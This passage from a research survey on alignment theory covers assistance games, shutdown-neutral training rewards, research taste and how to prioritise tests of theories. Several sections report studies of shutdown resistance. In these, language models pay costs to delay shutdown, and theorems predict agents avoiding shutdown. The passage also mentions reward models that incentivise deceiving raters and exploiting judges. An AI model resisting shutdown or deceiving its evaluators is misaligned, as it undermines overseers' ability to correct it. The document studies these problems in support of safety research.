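Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, found a similar weakness. A robot obeys less than it should if its model leaves out something people care about, and obeys more if its model includes irrelevant features. Even with a correct model, the robot obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best. This is desirable if the model is right, since people give bad orders, but it makes the off switch a poor safeguard against a wrong model. *Human Control* (2023) gives formal conditions under which an assistance-game agent accepts shutdown. Among other things, the agent must know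 what the person has observed, and the person must never request shutdown needlessly.

### Solving a large assistance game

For years researchers tested assistance games only in tiny settings, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. The machine has to plan while keeping track of every goal the person might have, which quickly becomes intractable, and it also needs a realistic model of how people behave.

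Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help a person build houses in a simplified version of Minecraft, where there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the person sees the house's blueprint. Both gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, mostly learned to do nothing. Early in training, the assistant can't predict what the house should look like, so most of the blocks it places are wrong and training favors building nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, then uses these predictions to compare possible actions. With the same simulated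 person, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house and AssistanceZero built 27%.

The off-switch theorem assumes a rational person, which proved a poor model of real people. After five minutes, human players had completed 42% of a house on average. Simulated players trained only to maximize reward had completed 96% or 97%, while one trained to imitate recorded players had completed 17%. A simulated player that combined imitation with planning reached 44%, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train the final assistant. The purely reward-maximizing models produced the worst assistants.

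The researchers compared the result with two assistants trained by imitation, as language models are early in their training. One learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the blueprint, as a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's next line. The other received further training on recordings of an expert human assistant. The table shows results with the simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
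|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The comparison favours AssistanceZero somewhat, because only nine recorded sessions showed the expert assisting, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation and be scored against the true goal. In a test with people, sixteen participants each built a house alone and with three assistants, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections. When a participant removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

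Training therefore kept two parts of the theory, the shared reward and the assistant's uncertainty about the goal. A neural network's estimate replaced the exact calculation over all possible goals, and recorded human behaviour replaced much of the assumption that people act rationally. The experiment didn't test the off-switch result, because the assistant could only move and change blocks and had no off switch to disable. The blueprint also specified the goal exactly, block by block, whereas a language model's users often can't specify what they want so precisely.

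### Preferences only between runs of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) suggests training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. The agent may prefer a good report to a bad one if shutdown comes at noon either way, but it must have no preference between either of those outcomes and any trajectory that ends at midnight. This proposal doesn't require the agent to have the right goal or to be uncertain about it.

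Having no preference between two runs is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose a short run can earn one coin or two, and a long run earns three. An agent that is indifferent between the one-coin short run and the long run should prefer the two-coin short run to the long run. Thornley's agent prefers two coins to one within the short run but has no preference between either short run and the long one. No utility function can represent these preferences, because both short runs would need the same utility as the long run but different utilities from each other. The agent's preferences are incomplete, so the theorems about shutdown that assume complete preferences don't apply to it.

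*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and has no preference if it chooses at random. The paper argues that choosing at random wouldn't lead the agent to resist shutdown half the time, because a deployed agent can usually only change the odds of an early shutdown, and must give something up to do so. Making that sacrifice would be like deciding to flip a coin and then paying someone to bias it. Thornley proves that, under further conditions, an agent with these preferences never makes the sacrifice. The argument that it won't resist shutdown also assumes that resistance always requires a sacrifice, so it doesn't cover an agent that can block shutdown without one.

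### A reward that discourages repetition

To produce such preferences, Thornley and colleagues have the agent repeat the same task many times, without being able to tell one run from another. On run i, the reward is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where c is the value of the coins collected, m is the most available in a run of the chosen length, N is how often the agent has already chosen that length, and k is the number of possible lengths. They set λ to 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in its first four runs. On the fifth, a perfect long run earns 0.9² = 0.81, while a perfect short run earns 0.9⁻² = 1.23. The agent can't deliberately alternate, because it doesn't know which run it is in. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best policy is to choose each length equally often at random and then collect as many coins as possible.

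The first experiments used simple agents, with lookup tables instead of neural networks, on small grids containing coins and a button that delays shutdown. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of how long to run before shutdown. With two possible lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. In the main example, agents trained with an ordinary reward almost always pressed the button and scored 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness. Agents trained with the new reward scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness.

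As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out, performance here is relative to the length of the run. If the best short run scores 5 and the best long run scores 9, an agent that splits its choices evenly between them gets the maximum usefulness score but averages only 7. The formula also requires m, which nobody will know exactly for a complicated task. A rough value may be enough, because in another grid, neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one length offered up to ten times as much as the other and the reward did not correct for the difference.

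### Tests on neural networks and language models

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to neural networks. On grids not seen in training, the new reward produced neutrality of about 0.75, compared with 0 for the ordinary reward. Usefulness also rose, from 0.67 to 0.74 with one algorithm and from 0.64 to 0.74 with another. Cullen and colleagues hadn't expected usefulness to rise and suspect that random choices reduce overfitting.

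The first version of *Towards shutdownable agents* also reported near-maximum neutrality for a language model. In an October 2026 update, the researchers disclosed that the order of the answer options had partly caused these results. They repeated the experiments with four larger models, randomized the order of the options and had the models do some reasoning before each answer. The models had to choose both a shutdown time and the quality of their work. Neutrality was between 0.65 and 0.88 after training with the new reward, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary training, and usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above.

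A harder test measured whether the models would accept lower scores to delay shutdown, a kind of choice they hadn't met in training. In one question, a model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with work scoring 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with work scoring 9. It can reduce the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but the scores then fall to 1 and 7. This trade raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 but lowers the score whether shutdown comes early or late, so a neutral agent should always refuse it. The table shows how often the models made this kind of trade, including in a second test where it raised the expected score only slightly.

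| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, new reward | Small gain, ordinary reward | Small gain, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

All the differences are in the predicted direction, but the theory's ideal agent would score 0%. The models learned to choose fairly randomly between shutdown times, yet in the main test they still usually gave something up to change the odds of each one. The experiment doesn't show whether the random choice fails to carry over to questions about probabilities or the models violate the proof's other conditions.

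The reward probably did more than make all the answers more random. Randomness alone would push the rates towards 50% but not below it, and in the second test Qwen's rate and, barely, Granite's fell below 50%. The models also still paid at least 95% of the time when changing the odds improved the work, and at most 8% of the time when it lowered both the quality and the expected score.

These are multiple-choice questions with every probability and cost stated. A deployed agent would have to notice such a trade-off during a long task and act on it. Cullen and colleagues plan to test agents that use computers and websites.

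### Comparison with learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a reward model to train a language model, spread without any theorem about shutdown. *PITA* (2025) describes the usual statistical assumption behind the reward model, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. If A scores one point more than B, people should prefer it 73% of the time. This is only a rough description of human judgment, but developers can check the reward model against new comparisons and need no model of how a user acts over a whole task. *Laminar* (2025) recounts that developers later extended reinforcement learning from human preferences to mathematical reasoning and to agents.

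Assistance games offer an explanation of this method's faults. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the method rewards a model for fooling the people who rate its answers, and gives it little reason to ask what a user wants. But they left the method out of their Minecraft comparison because people would find it hard to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. So the experiment doesn't show that assistance games work better than this method.

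One proposal for language models is to have one model play a user with a hidden task while another judges whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, since the judge knows the task. But it could still gain by exploiting the judge's mistakes, which the assistant's uncertainty about the task wouldn't correct.

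## Choosing which theories to test early

Researchers can propose frameworks much faster than they can test them. Nine years passed between the off-switch theorem and the first large assistance game, and the patterning experiment on a reward model took about 2,000 hours on high-end processors. Someone has to decide which theories to test first, usually without any evidence from a network. Researchers call the ability to choose well "research taste".

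### What research taste is

Research taste is the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry, according to the page *Research Taste* on LessWrong, an online forum that many alignment researchers use. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results.

Both researchers and AI models can be good at one of these and poor at another. Sherburn tested 20 models on eight research problems and compared them with 24 human experts. Each model chose which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent ran them, so the model's programming skill shouldn't affect its score. Sherburn measured taste by computing time, so a model that matches the expert's result in half the computing time has twice the expert's taste. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence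 interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

But Sherburn had already chosen the problems. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Deciding which framework to test is closer to picking a question than to designing a study.

### How far experts agree

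In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how often experienced researchers agree about which safety research is worth doing. They had an AI model write 135 research proposals and recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four of the researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it with one of the others.

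Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in 53% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, researchers who hadn't talked to each other agreed 49% of the time. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only when the researcher whose choice was being checked felt strongly confident, as in 65 of 353 comparisons.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time. That figure describes clear cases picked from a larger set on which the researchers mostly disagreed. They also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, so slower reading might have raised agreement.

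The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. An early experiment could settle many of the disagreements about facts, but not those about how much a question matters.

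AI models did worse. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and the other models' scores could all have come from guessing. One cause was that models favoured whichever proposal better answered the question that had prompted it, although they had been told not to focus on this. On the 74 pairs that came from different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

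### Whether the choices pay off

Experts can agree on a proposal that leads nowhere, so agreement is only a proxy for good judgment. Other proxies are flawed too. In *TastyBench*, Parv Mahajan and two colleagues (2025) found that models were bad at predicting how quickly papers would gather citations, but the team suspects that citations are a flawed measure of taste. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Scoring proposals against published work rewards following the crowd, which may be wrong. For example, the compression hypothesis inspired at least 21 studies, but only six clearly observed compression.

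In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each idea was a way of training a small language model to reduce one of seven measurable failures, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Chen and colleagues carried out each idea as its inventor described it. An idea scored above zero only if it improved the model on every one of several safety tests without significantly damaging its general abilities. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero.

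The researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so the study probably understates what they could achieve in normal work. But their situation resembles choosing a theory before its first test, and informed people in that situation were often wrong.

### What to ask of a new theory

Lawrence Chan, who found learning mechanics too modest in its aims, wants more research on theory. But Chan thinks a theory meant to explain much of deep learning should offer a clear new insight, comparable to relativity in physics, that sets it apart from learning theory before 2019. Without one, Chan would remain sceptical until the theory produced interesting experimental results. In Chan's view, singular learning theory has such an insight, which is that many parameter directions barely affect the loss, and computational mechanics has one of its own.

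This filter takes little effort because it requires only reading, but the reader has to know what counts as new. A theorist replied to Chan that the insights usually credited to singular learning theory are much older, and that most have nothing to do with singularities.

Daniel Murfet had earlier argued for a different standard, in an exchange with the critic who thought almost any test would have revealed the training stages in small transformers. Murfet held that an experiment confirming a fundamental theory supports far more conclusions than an isolated experiment does. Murfet added that the literature is full of isolated experiments that came with a story but led to no further progress.

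Murfet is right that a theory can extend a result to cases nobody has tested. But an experiment supports a theory only to the extent that the result would have been surprising without the theory. For example, patterning's success with a reward model is little evidence for the distinctive parts of singular learning theory, because patterning's formula doesn't depend on that theory.

The critic wanted evidence that the theory was useful, and would change their view of it substantially if it notably improved predictions of how models behave, even in a limited set of cases. Murfet accepted that there was no such proof yet.

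Experimental evidence may be slow to arrive for the problems that matter most. One critic explained that nobody can properly test methods for recognizing a scheming AI from its internals, because nobody has such a system to study. Researchers may not need a theory for questions they can answer by experiment, but without an experiment they don't know whether to trust the theory. A partial solution is to test theories on questions that an experiment can answer, but keep the answer from the theorists until they have made their prediction. This at least shows whether a theory can predict the result without being adjusted to fit it.

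Others would rather support several theories at once. One participant in the exchange about singular learning theory argued that few approaches could support strong claims about a model before its training ends, which matters if the model might be dangerous during training. The same person wanted tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year for each of several theoretical programmes. If ten theories each have a 10% chance of being right, and their chances are independent, at least one is right with probability

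1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

However, the frameworks in this report aren't independent. Singular learning theory and the bound that did best in Zhang and Louis's audit both assume that training favours solutions that a large share of parameter settings produce. Evidence against that assumption would weaken both, so the theories tested early should also include some that don't rely on it.

### A first test in five steps

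Whichever standard one prefers, the failures of earlier frameworks suggest a sequence for a first test. The cheap steps come first.

1. Write down the prediction before running anything, including the result that would count against it. The AI agents in Chen and colleagues' study had to describe each method in full before training, and they couldn't edit the description afterwards.
2. Name the baseline. It should be the simplest quantity that might predict the same outcome, such as the training loss, the number of parameters or the number of training steps.
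3. Check the estimator where the answer is known, as Lau and colleagues did with linear networks. Then vary the settings that the theory leaves open and see how far the estimate moves.
4. Change the network without changing its behaviour, for example by rescaling its layers, and check that the quantity stays the same.
5. Repeat the test on larger networks, with the prediction and the baseline unchanged. If the estimator needs new settings at each size, choose them without looking at the outcome.

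Krakovna and Kramar's shutdown theorem shows why the baseline matters. With nine places to stay as alternatives to shutdown, it predicts that at least 90% of trained agents will avoid shutdown. But an agent with no goal that picks one of the ten outcomes at random also avoids shutdown 90% of the time. A result of 90% is therefore no evidence that the trained agents learned goals unless the experiment can distinguish them from random agents.

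The experimenters can fix this by putting two doors in front of the agent, one leading to shutdown and the other to all nine places. An agent that picks a door at random then avoids shutdown only half the time, while the theorem still predicts at least 90%. For the third step, the experimenters could run the same test on agents programmed with known goals. For the fourth, they could split shutdown into ten harmless variants, as Thorstad's objection suggests. Counting all 19 outcomes equally would then predict that only 47% of agents avoid shutdown.

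### How much a passed test should change our minds

Say that a theory is "true" if its main prediction will hold in large networks. Let p be the probability of this before the test, a the chance that a true theory passes, and b the chance that a false one does. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a pass is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Nobody has measured these quantities for alignment frameworks, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose one theory in ten is true. Theorists often choose a toy model that suits their theory, which makes a toy-model test easy to pass, so we assume that 90% of true theories and 50% of false ones pass it. A test against a good baseline is harder, and we assume that 80% of true theories and 10% of false ones pass. The table applies these rates to 100 theories. The last row assumes that passing one test doesn't change a false theory's chance of passing the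 other.

| Test | True theories that pass | False theories that pass | Chance that a theory that passed is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Toy model | 9 | 45 | 17% |
| Baseline | 8 | 9 | 47% |
| Both | 7.2 | 4.5 | 62% |

Passing the toy test barely raises the probability that a theory is true, because false theories pass it so often. Failing either test lowers that probability to about 2%.

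The usefulness of the baseline test depends on how hard the baseline is to beat. About 40% of the complexity measures in Jiang and colleagues' study beat the training loss, which was an easy baseline there. If 40% of all theories passed a baseline test, including 80% of the true ones, a pass would raise the probability that a theory is true only from 10% to 20%, which is little better than the toy test.

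The same arithmetic gives a rough value for research taste. Imagine that we draw theories in pairs from this group and ask a judge to keep the better one of each pair. In 1% of pairs both theories are true, in 18% exactly one is, and in 81% neither is. If the judge recognizes the true theory 77% of the time when there is only one, the share of true theories among those kept is

0.01 + 0.18 × 0.77 ≈ 15%

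If the judge is right 60% of the time, about 12% of the chosen theories hold up, and even a perfect judge only raises this to 19%. Choosing between pairs helps slightly less than a toy test if the judge is good, but it takes minutes instead of weeks. This estimate is generous to human judges because it treats the 77% agreement on clear cases as accuracy about which theories are true.

### Which test to run first

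A weak test may still be worth running first if it is quick. Suppose the toy test takes one week per theory and the baseline test takes four. Running the toy test on all 100 theories takes 100 weeks, and running the baseline test on the 54 that pass takes another 216, for a total of 316. Starting with the baseline test takes 400 weeks, plus 17 more to run the toy test on the 17 theories that pass, for a total of 417.

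In general, the test to run first is the one with the lowest

cost / chance that a theory fails

This ratio is 1/0.46, or about 2.2, for the toy test and 4/0.83, or about 4.8, for the baseline test. The toy test therefore goes first, but the baseline test would go first if it took less than about 1.8 weeks.

One could also skip the toy test. The baseline test alone takes 400 weeks and lets through 8 true theories and 9 false ones, compared with 7.2 and 4.5 when both tests are used. If each theory that passes then gets a year-long study on large models, studying the additional false theories would take far longer than the toy tests. Those studies may still be worth doing if losing a true theory would be a disaster.

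### When a young theory deserves patience

The example assumes that 80% of true theories pass the test. A new theory often has a poor estimator, or none, and may fail for that reason alone. If only 30% of true theories and 10% of false ones passed at this stage, a failure would lower the probability that the theory is true from 10% to 8%, instead of to 2%. Abandoning a theory over such a failure would be a mistake. A pass would also mean less, raising the probability to 25% instead of 47%.

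There are precedents for waiting. The accuracy of the learning-coefficient estimator on linear networks surprised even Murfet, and muP built on years of earlier research that had not yet given engineers a way to transfer a learning rate.

The theorist who disagreed with Chan about singular learning theory compared deep learning theory to early twentieth-century physics, which was obviously worth pursuing even though physicists couldn't yet predict the fate of the sun. Chan answered that by the 1930s physicists already knew a lot about the sun, including from its light that it contained hydrogen and helium. Four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7% more than one helium nucleus, and Arthur Eddington had suggested in the 1920s that the sun's energy came from this lost mass. Chan sees only rudimentary equivalents of these findings in deep learning, which has useful statistical regularities but no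 comparable account of why training works.

Chan thought Lord Kelvin was a better comparison. In the nineteenth century, Kelvin calculated that the sun was about 20 million years old, but fossils and the slow pace of evolution pointed to hundreds of millions of years or more. Kelvin couldn't have found the right answer by working harder on the same theory, because it lacked radioactivity and relativity.

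Nobody can be sure at the time whether a theory is immature or missing something essential, but partial successes and a specific diagnosis of each failure help distinguish the two. The Local Interaction Basis, for example, failed on language models. Its inventors reported the failure, and some of them went on to develop parameter decomposition. But Conklin and colleagues' explanation of why some language models don't compress could be used to excuse almost any result. A theorist who asks for more time should be able to name the part that isn't ready and predict what will happen once it is.

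### What changes when AI does the work

AI is changing how much work both proofs and experiments take. Hall and Myers point out that it is solving very complex open problems in mathematics at a remarkable rate. A new theorem about neural networks used to show at least that someone had thought an idea worth months of work, but it is becoming weaker evidence of that. None of the five checks in this report requires a proof, so more theorems mainly mean more theories waiting to be tested.

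Experiments are also getting cheaper. Chen and colleagues set five AI agents to work on each alignment failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tested it in about half an hour on one processor and used the result to plan the next attempt. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while the team paid human researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours therefore cost about $960, excluding processors, which is less than paying one researcher for eight hours.

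The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the human researchers had worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the agents could learn from their results and the humans couldn't. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150, so it includes some luck. A more direct test of taste compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

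These agents were improving training methods, and nobody knows whether they would be as good at testing theories. But many of the necessary tests have a clear score. An agent could check an estimator against linear networks, rescale a network's layers or compare a new measure with the training loss. An agent could also repeat old tests on new models, which is worth doing because weighted alpha ranked older image classifiers well but was much less reliable on versions with improved training.

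When tests take little effort, researchers can more easily fool themselves. A false theory with a 10% chance of passing a test has an 88% chance of passing at least once if someone tries 20 independent variants of it. Researchers therefore need to report how many variants they tried and keep a final test that they don't use during the search. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents for this purpose. They also required each agent to improve on several benchmarks at once, because they found that gains from improving a model on a single benchmark didn't generalize.

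Some choices will take a lot of human effort for longer than others. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early evidence that it can't. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that AI can take over tasks with an easily checked numerical score, but that people still have to decide which scores are worth raising. Devising a score for whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models is especially hard. The parenthesis-sorting experiment worked because Li and colleagues thought of testing strings on which the counting and nesting rules disagree. Before a cheap experiment can help test a theory about advanced AI, someone has to think of a similar case, where the competing explanations predict different results.
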